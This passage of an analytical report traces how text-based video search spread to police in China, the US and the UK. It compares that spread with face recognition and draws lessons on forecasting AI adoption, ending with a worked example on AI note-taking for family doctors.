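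Text-based video search came later than face recognition and runs largely on the same cameras. If a lack of connected cameras was the main obstacle to face recognition, text search should spread quickly wherever those cameras already exist.

### How a sentence finds a clip

The software relies on a vision-language model, which developers train on pictures and text together. The best-known example is CLIP, which the American company OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has one neural network for pictures and another for text, and both output lists of numbers of the same length. Developers train the networks on large batches of captioned photographs, adjusting them so that each photograph's list moves closer to the list for its own caption and further from those for other captions. FaceNet learned in a similar way, but it compared two photographs of the same person instead of a photograph and its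 caption.

A search then takes three steps.

1. As video arrives, the software cuts out the people and vehicles, turns each picture into a list of numbers and stores it with the time and the camera's location.
2. The officer types a description, and the text network turns it into a list too.
3. The software scores every stored list against the typed one and shows the clips with the highest scores.

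If each list has a length of 1, the score for lists x and y is

similarity = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + …

Suppose each list had only three numbers and the list for "woman in a red hat" were (0.8, 0.6, 0). A picture of such a woman might have the list (0.6, 0.8, 0) and score 0.96. A picture of a man in a red hat, with the list (0.8, 0, 0.6), would score 0.64, and a picture of a white van, with the list (0, 0, 1), would score zero.

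A face search needs a photograph of the person, and at most one person in the database is the right match. A text search needs only a description, but dozens of people may fit it. Like a face search without a similarity threshold, it returns the nearest matches even when nobody fits, so even the top result may be wrong. The officer still has to identify the people in the clips, perhaps by running a face search on the clearest frame.

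Many older cameras could label a person's sex or coat colour, but they only recognised features their developers had chosen in advance. With a vision-language model, an officer can search for a wheeled suitcase or a ladder on a truck without anyone first building a detector for it.

### From the research to the first products

Researchers were working on finding people by description before CLIP. *SA-Person* (2025) cites a 2017 conference paper on the subject, *Person search with natural language description*. Early methods mostly learned to match whole images with whole sentences. According to *Speech-based Person Retrieval* (2026), researchers later moved to matching details and then to adapting large pretrained models, which can already recognize a hat or a rucksack. CLIP is common background for this work, and *ROGLE* (2026), another recent method, also cites it.

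Flock Safety (2025), an Atlanta company that runs the largest network of licence plate cameras in the United States, announced the earliest dated police product, FreeForm, on 13 February 2025. It let officers search for vehicles across the company's plate readers and video cameras using plain language, such as a white pickup with a ladder in the back. Police could apply for early access that day. Early users had to pay for it and take part in testimonials or other marketing, according to *Introducing FreeForm*, so their praise is weak evidence that it worked.

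Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, followed on 9 June 2025 with a video recorder that supports text search. Its examples included "person walking a dog" and "child carrying a backpack", and Hikvision (2025) said the system answered within seconds. In September the company added text search to two of its main software platforms, so customers no longer had to buy that recorder to use it (Hikvision, 2025). Its Chinese rival Dahua also offers text search, along with alarms that users define in words, according to Dahua's *Xinghan Large-Scale AI Models*.

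A smaller supplier may have sold something similar earlier, so February 2025 is the latest possible date for the first product.

### What Chinese police have been buying

The fullest account of the Chinese upgrades is Olcott's (2026) Financial Times article, *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, which draws on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts. Olcott found that local governments across the country were adding newer AI to networks that mostly date from the mid-2010s.

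The push began in 2024, when the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predicting crime. His order followed a series of violent street attacks, many by people the police were not watching. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the old system was "reactive" and poor at reading the intentions of people outside explicit surveillance. Olcott paraphrases the order, so we can't tell whether the minister asked for text search in particular or set a deadline.

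The purchases were small. Budgets in the 12 tenders ran from just under 1 million renminbi to about 10 million per district (roughly US$150,000 to US$1.5 million). Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 renminbi for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour. That is about US$760 per camera, compared with the US$540 that Moscow paid in 2019 to add face recognition to a camera it already had.

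Analysts estimate that the first generation of cameras cost 300 billion renminbi, including installation. If each of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts held one tender of the size Olcott found, the total would be 3 to 30 billion renminbi, or 1% to 10% of that cost. Some places will buy more than once and others not at all, but the range fits Olcott's conclusion that authorities are adding functions to existing systems rather than rebuilding them.

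Some police forces keep their cameras and replace only the servers that collect the video on its way to a central data centre. The new servers, which sellers call "AI PCs", analyse the video locally. This cuts cloud computing costs, and the change is not visible from the street. Newer cameras contain chips that do part of the analysis.

Not every old camera is suitable for text-based search. Many have been exposed to heat and humidity for a decade, and a new AI camera can cost up to three times as much as an older one. Some local governments have also been late paying for their existing systems. Hikvision pulled out of five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, and one person with direct knowledge told Olcott that payment problems were the reason.

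The tenders are better evidence of upgrades to surveillance systems than of text search. Yaodu's tender was for behaviour alerts. Police in Datong, a northern city, asked for cameras that recognise sex, posture and clothing, which older software can also do from a fixed menu. The evidence for text search comes from Hikvision's product launches and its executives, one of whom told Olcott that police "can feed the system a text prompt, and it finds the footage". Industry executives said that police in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, were saving a lot of time with their upgraded system. Companies that sell these systems have an interest in saying so, and no police force has published a count of searches.

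There is also no reliable figure for the number of cameras involved. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* refers to "millions of old cameras", but Olcott gives no total. Her sample of 12 tenders is also very small compared with the 76,000 notices that ChinaFile collected on the original build-up.

### Plate readers that also find people

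Flock already had a connected network when it launched FreeForm. The International Association of Chiefs of Police estimated that about 40% of American law enforcement agencies used plate readers in some form by 2022, according to ASIS International. In February 2025, Flock had more than 4,800 agencies as customers, over a quarter of the roughly 18,000 in the country. Fortune (2026) reported in August that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share its data.

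These are customers of the network, and Flock has not said how many pay for text search. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* gives the best evidence of use, reporting that police departments around the country had used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to look for people, with queries such as "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. The true number of searches is probably higher, because the reporters had only the records they could obtain. Even so, hundreds of searches is far below the 25,000 face searches that British police run every month.

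FreeForm's purpose changed quickly. In February 2025, Flock Safety announced it as a way to find vehicles and promised a content policy to prevent "subjective and invasive searches". *Flock FreeForm*, the current product page, suggests searching for a "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and says officers can also search video shared by other agencies. 404 Media found that some officers' queries mentioned a person's race or signs of their politics despite the policy.

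In August 2025 the company introduced Flock Intelligence, which lets users search records and other data as well as images in ordinary language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). Privacy advocates called it "abominable". A year later Flock announced changes to its platform after documented abuses by some police officers.

### British detectives and recorded video

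British police mostly use the new software on recordings. Detectives investigating a murder collect video from shops, buses and doorbells, and somebody has to watch it. This work doesn't need a connected network, because officers have already gathered the files.

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police reported that AI had analysed more than 16,000 hours of video in 23 major cases and saved 454 officer days. At eight hours a day, that is about 3,600 hours of work, less than a quarter of the length of the footage. Officers probably never watched all such footage at normal speed, and they still have to check what the software finds. In the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the Home Office cites a kidnapping case in which police reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, but it doesn't say how many staff took part or how long the review would otherwise have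 taken.

It is unclear from either account whether detectives typed descriptions or picked from a menu, so these are examples of automated video analysis but may not involve text search.

The government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, that month with £75 million over three years. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists rapid analysis of security video among the centre's priorities for its first year. Chief constables will still decide what their own forces use. Statewatch notes that England and Wales have no law specifically on police use of AI, citing a research project that had mapped 70 uses of AI in the criminal justice system.

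### Nobody has published an independent accuracy test

No independent test of a text-search product sold to police appears to be public. Hikvision says its software significantly lowers false detection rates but doesn't give a rate. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* covers three forces and was due to finish in April 2026, but its stated aims concern costs, benefits and lessons for other forces. PoliceAI has promised independent tests of accuracy and bias.

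A proper test would have to measure how many of the returned clips fit the description and how many fitting clips the software missed. An officer can see on the screen when a returned clip doesn't fit. Missed clips stay hidden, as missed matches do in face recognition, and they matter most when a detective searches instead of watching the whole recording.

Academic scores are a poor substitute for evidence from real use. *Speech-based Person Retrieval* points out that well-formed descriptions are not always available in practice, and researchers are still working on telling apart pedestrians who look alike. A witness's description, such as "a dark jacket, maybe blue", gives the software much less information than a careful caption.

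Errors matter more when the software raises alarms by itself, as Yaodu's does. Staff then have to check every false alert, as they do with live face recognition.

A government that mainly wants to deter people may not care how accurate its surveillance is. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told The New York Times that surveillance doesn't need high accuracy to have the desired effect, as long as people believe somebody is watching (*China's security state sells an AI dream*, 2025). That could help explain why buyers have not waited for test results.

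### The two lags compared

CLIP is more comparable to the 2012 ImageNet result than to the 2014 face benchmark scores, because CLIP and the ImageNet result each introduced a general method that others then turned into police tools. The table therefore counts from 2012 for face recognition and from 2021 for text-based video search.

| Step | Face recognition | Text search |
|---|---|---|
| General method | autumn 2012 | early 2021 |
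| First known police use or sale | August 2016 (3.8 years) | February 2025 (about 4 years) |
| Routine use on most of a city's cameras | Moscow, January 2020 (7.3 years) | no documented case after nearly 6 years |

Counting face recognition from the 2014 benchmark instead gives 2.3 years to first police use, which makes text search look slower. Counting text search from the 2017 paper gives about eight years. Text search did not reach the police faster by either count, even though the cameras were already there. Developers still had to make the models work on small, blurred figures and run cheaply enough for every camera, which probably took much of the four years.

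Text-based video search spread faster than face recognition after the first sale. In June 2018, twenty-two months after British police first tried live face recognition, London and Cardiff were still running trials and Moscow had connected a few thousand cameras at most. Twenty-two months after FreeForm's launch, Flock's customers could buy text search for cameras they already used, and Chinese police were upgrading their cameras district by district.

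The American case best supports the network explanation, because agencies that rarely managed to deploy live face recognition could get text search from one company that already connected their cameras. But text search also needs no watchlist and no officers waiting beside a van, and most city bans were aimed at face recognition. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the network.

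In Britain, PoliceAI plans to test tools for handling digital evidence in up to ten police forces during 2026 and 2027, then extend them to all forces in 2027. By comparison, live face recognition had reached 14 forces ten years after the Notting Hill trial.

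## What can this history tell forecasters about other AI capabilities?

Forecasters should predict when a technology will arrive separately from how heavily people will use it. British police tried live face recognition before Moscow did, for example, but Moscow soon used it on a far larger scale. Economists have measured both arrival times and levels of use for dozens of older technologies, which gives forecasters a starting point. Past forecasts about surveillance are a reason for caution, because they often got the direction right but the cause, quantity or date wrong.

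### How economists measure diffusion

The oldest method counts adopters. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American maize fields planted with hybrid seed and found an S-shaped curve in each state. The usual formula is

share of users = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the final share, m is the date when half of that share has adopted, and r sets the speed. If everybody eventually adopts and r is 0.69, the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year. A technology that 16% of people use would then reach 28%, 43% and 60% over the next three years. Economists explain the shape in two main ways. Some think that large or skilled firms gain from a new tool earlier than others, and some think that users learn about it from one another.

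On an S-curve of adoption, a police force with one van and a city with 105,000 cameras each count as one adopter. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies stop following an S-curve once researchers also count how much each adopter uses them. Later work therefore separates when a country adopts a technology from how much the country uses it. According to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, national curves have much the same shape, but late adoption shifts a country's curve to the right and light use shifts it down.

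Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so they inferred that a country whose steamship fleet was still growing steeply late in the record had started late. They estimated that steam and motor ships, which date from a 1788 patent, reached the United States in 1813, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. They dropped about a third of their 1,278 data series because the resulting dates were impossible or too imprecise.

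The average lag from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country was 47 years, and the median was 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45. The lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for each decade later a technology was invented. This trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so computers did not start it.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The table shows seven of them.

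| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | Depth of use in poorer countries, compared with rich ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The data behind the 4G row count everyone who lives within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they use it, so the row may overstate 4G's success in poorer countries.

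Forecasters can't simply extend the trend to AI, because if the internet's six-year lag kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, it would reach zero for anything invented after about 1997. The lags also depend on which date counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives a lag of 37 years. If we date face recognition from Woodrow Bledsoe's work in 1964, British police took 52 years to use it on a crowd, about as long as the telephone took to reach the average country. If we date it from the 2014 benchmark scores, they took 2.3 years.

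The type of technology matters more than the country in explaining lags. In Fink and colleagues' data, differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28%. Comin and colleagues found that the same countries tend to lead in most technologies. Surveillance fits this pattern badly, since Moscow deployed it at city scale before London or New York, which are richer.

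### Scoring a 2020 forecast of surveillance in 2025

In July 2020 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, wrote a scenario for Foretell, a CSET project that asked volunteers to put probabilities on measurable events. The scenario, *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020), described the world of 2025 in enough detail to check.

| What Clark expected by 2025 | What happened | Result |
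|---|---|---|
| Little overt surveillance in the United States, advanced systems in China | American police mostly searched stored photographs, though immigration officers began scanning faces in the street | mostly right |
| Democracies pass laws that restrict the technology | The EU banned most live use by police, but Britain bought more vans and several American bans loosened | half right |
| Authoritarian countries develop and sell most of it | China led the export trade, but the United States was close behind | right about the leader, wrong about its share |
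| The pandemic speeds up development and deployment | Sales of ordinary equipment fell in 2020 | mostly wrong |

The last row matters most because the pandemic drove the scenario. Governments did buy cameras that measure body temperature, and worldwide sales reached US$1.3 billion in 2020, according to Security Today's *Total Video Surveillance Market Jumps to $24 Billion in 2021* (2021). Excluding those cameras, the market for video surveillance equipment shrank by 3.8%. Clark also expected researchers to move towards surveillance topics. But papers on person re-identification, which had grown by about 40% a year over the decade, levelled off in 2020, according to *Measuring AI Development* (Clark, Miller and Gelles, 2021).

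Clark gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the scenario as a whole. Foretell attached questions with definite answers to it, so its forecasters can be graded with a Brier score. The score is the sum, over all possible answers to a question, of the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if that answer came true and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

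The table scores three forecasting questions. Two are Foretell questions that the RAND Forecasting Initiative has archived, *How much new funding will facial recognition companies raise* (2020) and *What percentage of U.S. news articles about facial recognition* (2020). The third is *Will facial recognition be banned in at least 3 more U.S. cities*, from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Question about 2020 | Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Score for giving every answer equal odds |
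|---|---|---|---|
| New funding for face recognition companies, July to December | 6% (under US$200 million) | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Share of US news on face recognition with a negative tone, July to September | 28% (40% to 50%) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| At least three more US cities ban the technology | 87% (yes) | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The funding forecast was worse than a blind guess, even though the question stayed open until 7 December, more than five months into the six-month period. Late reporting may explain part of the error, because the question counted only deals that the business database Crunchbase had recorded within 30 days, and about a fifth of new funding usually appears later.

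CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* compared forecasts by Foretell's volunteers with a statistical projection of past trends on 16 questions. It measured each error as a fraction of the projection's 95% margin (the range that should contain the true value 19 times out of 20). The volunteers did better, with an average error of 0.34 compared with the projection's 0.56. But two of their four biggest misses were about face recognition, where they expected funding and controversy to stay on trend and both fell sharply.

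Start-up funding was also a poor measure of deployment. It fell in 2020, yet police in Russia, India and Britain later expanded their use of the technology. A better question would have been how many cameras run recognition or how many searches police make.

### A billion cameras and full coverage

In late 2019 IHS Markit forecast that the number of surveillance cameras would grow from 770 million to a billion worldwide in 2021, and from 70 million to 85 million in the United States, according to Biometric Update's *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021*. The forecast covered only professionally installed cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Global sales of video surveillance equipment projected to surpass $20 billion*.

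Whether the forecast came true depends on whose count is used. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* puts the total at 765 million cameras in 2022 and expects growth of 6% a year. At that rate, the total would reach a billion around 2027. The two firms probably count different things, since their figures would otherwise imply no growth in three years.

An earlier forecast by the same firm correctly predicted growth but was almost certainly too high. TechNode's *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years* (2017) reports the forecast of 626 million for 2020. IHS Markit's later numbers for China suggest a total nearer 490 million, which would make the forecast more than a quarter too high.

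China's target for 2020 is harder to grade because later accounts changed its wording. The 2015 policy covered only "key" public areas, but Fortune and CSET later described the goal as 100% of public spaces. Officials could also declare success early. In October 2015, five months after the policy came out, Beijing's police said that cameras covered the whole city, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Beijing Entirely Covered by 'Sky Net' Video Surveillance System* (2015).

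Local governments probably came close to installing the cameras by the policy's deadline, but they had not finished connecting them, which was the policy's other promise.

Anyone with a list of sites and a date could have checked what share were connected. An inspector who visited 200 sites chosen at random and found 85% connected would know the true share to within about 5 percentage points.

### Slow institutions or a fast buyer?

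Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They expect it to spread as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had rearranged buildings, jobs and management around them. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that examines the argument, explains a further step in it, that developers need experience from real use to improve their systems, so each advance has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

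In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, and pairs each stage with a measure. Benchmarks can track methods, but only economic statistics can show adaptation. He notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that AI saves a quarter of the time people spend using it.

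Newer surveys show that more people use AI, but still not very intensively. Self-reported use reached 62% in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Nearly 90% of users used AI every week, but only a quarter, or about 16% of all respondents, used it every day. One survey of AI use at work found a fall, while two others found a rise towards 50%.

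Agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of answering questions, started later. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% were experimenting. Those figures are a year old and almost certainly too low now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks and mixed evidence for the economy as a whole.

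Moscow's nine-month expansion, Clearview AI's first year with American police and the immigration officers' phone app all look like fast adaptation. In each case the buyer wanted the tool and already had the equipment, or needed almost none.

These cases and the electricity argument mostly describe different stretches of time. Moscow's nine months came after five years of improving software and cheaper computing, and the city had spent even longer building its camera network. Diffusion would have looked slow to someone watching from 2014 but almost immediate to someone watching from April 2019. The practical disagreement is about how many other buyers are already as prepared as Moscow was in 2019.

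Critics of the slow view also doubt that old obstacles will last. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that safety-critical fields change slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. *Lab vs. Life* says that a system with superhuman coding skills might pick up general abilities and need less practice in each new field.

The surveillance record can't show how quickly AI agents could connect separate systems, because people did that slow work. If agents can do much of it, the job could take far less time than it took Chinese police.

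Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, distinguishes between inventing a technology and spreading it, which he calls diffusion. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when ordinary firms across the economy can use it, which requires many competently trained engineers. Ding has judged China much weaker at diffusion than at innovation.

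China's rapid purchases of face recognition are consistent with Ding's argument. A county police force can buy a finished system from Hikvision, but a furniture factory that wants to use AI has to work out what to do with it. Chinese police were slow to join separate systems together, which did require local technical skill. Fast adoption of surveillance is therefore weak evidence that a country will be quick to use AI in its factories or hospitals.

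### A procedure for forecasting

The record suggests six steps.

1. Name the milestone and the evidence that would prove it. "Half of family doctors use it for most appointments, according to a survey" is a forecast that somebody can check. "AI transforms medicine" is not.
2. List everything the capability needs besides the model, such as equipment, connections between systems, data, staff to check the output, and money.
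3. Find out which of these already exist in the place in question. The missing item that takes longest to supply usually sets the pace.
4. Identify who decides to buy. One agency with a budget can move in months, but thousands of separate buyers rarely do.
5. Find the legal hurdle, and check whether it blocks the use or only adds paperwork. The EU's ban stopped most live use by police, while the Bridges ruling in Britain led to better policies and then to more vans.
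6. Set a range by comparing the case with ones that lacked the same things. Moscow needed nine months with a connected network. Uganda, which had few cameras, needed three and a half years. China is still connecting its cameras after more than ten.

The third step does most of the work, and forecasters easily skip it because news about AI is mostly about models.

### Worked example: AI notes for family doctors

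Doctors have begun to use software that transcribes appointments and drafts the medical notes. This software is a useful test of whether the history of visual surveillance applies to other AI capabilities, because it differs from surveillance in most respects.

**Milestone.** At least half of family doctors in the United Kingdom use AI to draft the notes of most of their appointments.

**Inputs.** Speech recognition and summarising work well enough to sell. Doctors already have computers and electronic records. Two companies supply the record systems of nearly all English practices, but the links between those systems and the note-taking software are incomplete. Doctors also have to find time to check each draft note.

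**Buyer and law.** Most practices are independent businesses, though regional health bodies pay for much of their software. NHS England's 2025 guidance requires products that summarise consultations to be registered as medical devices, which adds paperwork but doesn't block their use.

The starting point is a December 2025 report by the Nuffield Trust, a British health research charity, which found that 28% of about 2,000 family doctors surveyed used AI at work. About 16% of all the doctors surveyed used it for notes.

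We can use the S-curve to convert this into dates. At 16% adoption, there are 0.19 users for every non-user. That ratio has to reach 1 for half of doctors to use the software at all.

But some doctors will use it only occasionally. If two-thirds of users come to rely on it for most appointments, 75% of doctors must be users before half of all doctors use it routinely. The ratio of users to non-users must then reach 3, which takes ln(3 ÷ 0.19) ÷ r, or about 2.76 ÷ r.

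| Growth in the ratio of users to non-users | Users by December 2026 | Half use it at all | Half use it for most appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 36% | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| Doubles each year | 28% | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Grows by half each year | 22% | early 2030 | autumn 2032 |

A reasonable forecast is the end of 2029, with perhaps an 80% chance that the date falls between mid-2028 and late 2032. The three speeds are assumptions, because one survey gives a single point on the curve, which isn't enough to estimate its slope. A second survey would quickly narrow the range, because the three speeds imply quite different shares as early as the end of 2026.

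Two events could push the date outside the range. If both record suppliers built note-taking into their systems at no extra charge, most doctors could get it within months, much as Flock's customers got text search for cameras they already used. If a wrong note caused a serious injury, regulators might suspend the products.

A forecast based on historical lags in medicine would have given a much later date. Kidney and liver transplants and heart surgery took 13 to 19 years on average to reach a new country, according to Fink and colleagues. But those techniques needed surgical teams and operating theatres, and the figures measure how long a technique took to reach a country, not how long it took for half of the country's doctors to use it.

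The assumption about depth of use also matters. If only a quarter of the doctors who had the software used it routinely, which is the share of daily users in the general population, doctors would never reach the milestone, even if all of them signed up.

### Where the comparison breaks

In the fastest surveillance cases, a single organisation wanted the tool, paid for it and decided where to use it. Most uses of AI in the economy involve many firms with different needs, so Moscow's nine months is closer to a lower limit than an average. The Moscow timeline is a fair guide for other state purchases, such as software that screens tax returns or listens to intercepted calls.

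Surveillance also spreads without the cooperation of the people it affects. Nobody in Moscow had to download anything, learn a skill or agree to have their face scanned. But a patient can refuse to let software record an appointment, and an office worker can ignore a new AI assistant. Forecasters should therefore expect lower depth of use for tools that need people's cooperation.

Hardware has the opposite effect. China spent more than a decade putting up cameras before face recognition was good enough to use on them. A chatbot runs in a data centre and reaches people through phones they already own, which is probably the main reason 62% of people could be using one within four years. Software of this kind is likely to reach users faster than the surveillance lags suggest, though people may not come to use it deeply any sooner.

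Face recognition is a narrow task. A match is right or wrong, and NIST could measure the error rate on millions of photographs, though many buyers didn't wait for the results. An agent that handles a company's correspondence can fail in thousands of ways, and a buyer couldn't tell from any single score that it works, which could delay cautious buyers. But companies in many trades can also adopt a general model at once, each for its own narrow task, and that has no parallel in the history of surveillance cameras.

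The most serious problem is selection, because people write histories of technologies that spread, as face recognition did, and rarely of those that stalled. Clark and colleagues reported that the best score on a hard re-identification test nearly doubled between 2018 and 2021, yet there is little public evidence that police routinely use the technique across a city. Early failures can mislead too. A forecaster who generalized from the failure of Tampa's street cameras in 2003 would have expected no progress over the next decade.

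A fairer sample would start from a list that someone wrote before the outcomes were known. Clark and colleagues made a short one in 2021. They chose re-identification and speaker recognition (identifying people by voice) as emerging capabilities that governments should watch, and image synthesis (generating realistic pictures) as a more mature comparison. Image generators reached a mass public within about two years, partly because users needed only a web browser. With a few dozen such entries, a forecaster could count how often promising capabilities spread, which can't be learned from a single success.
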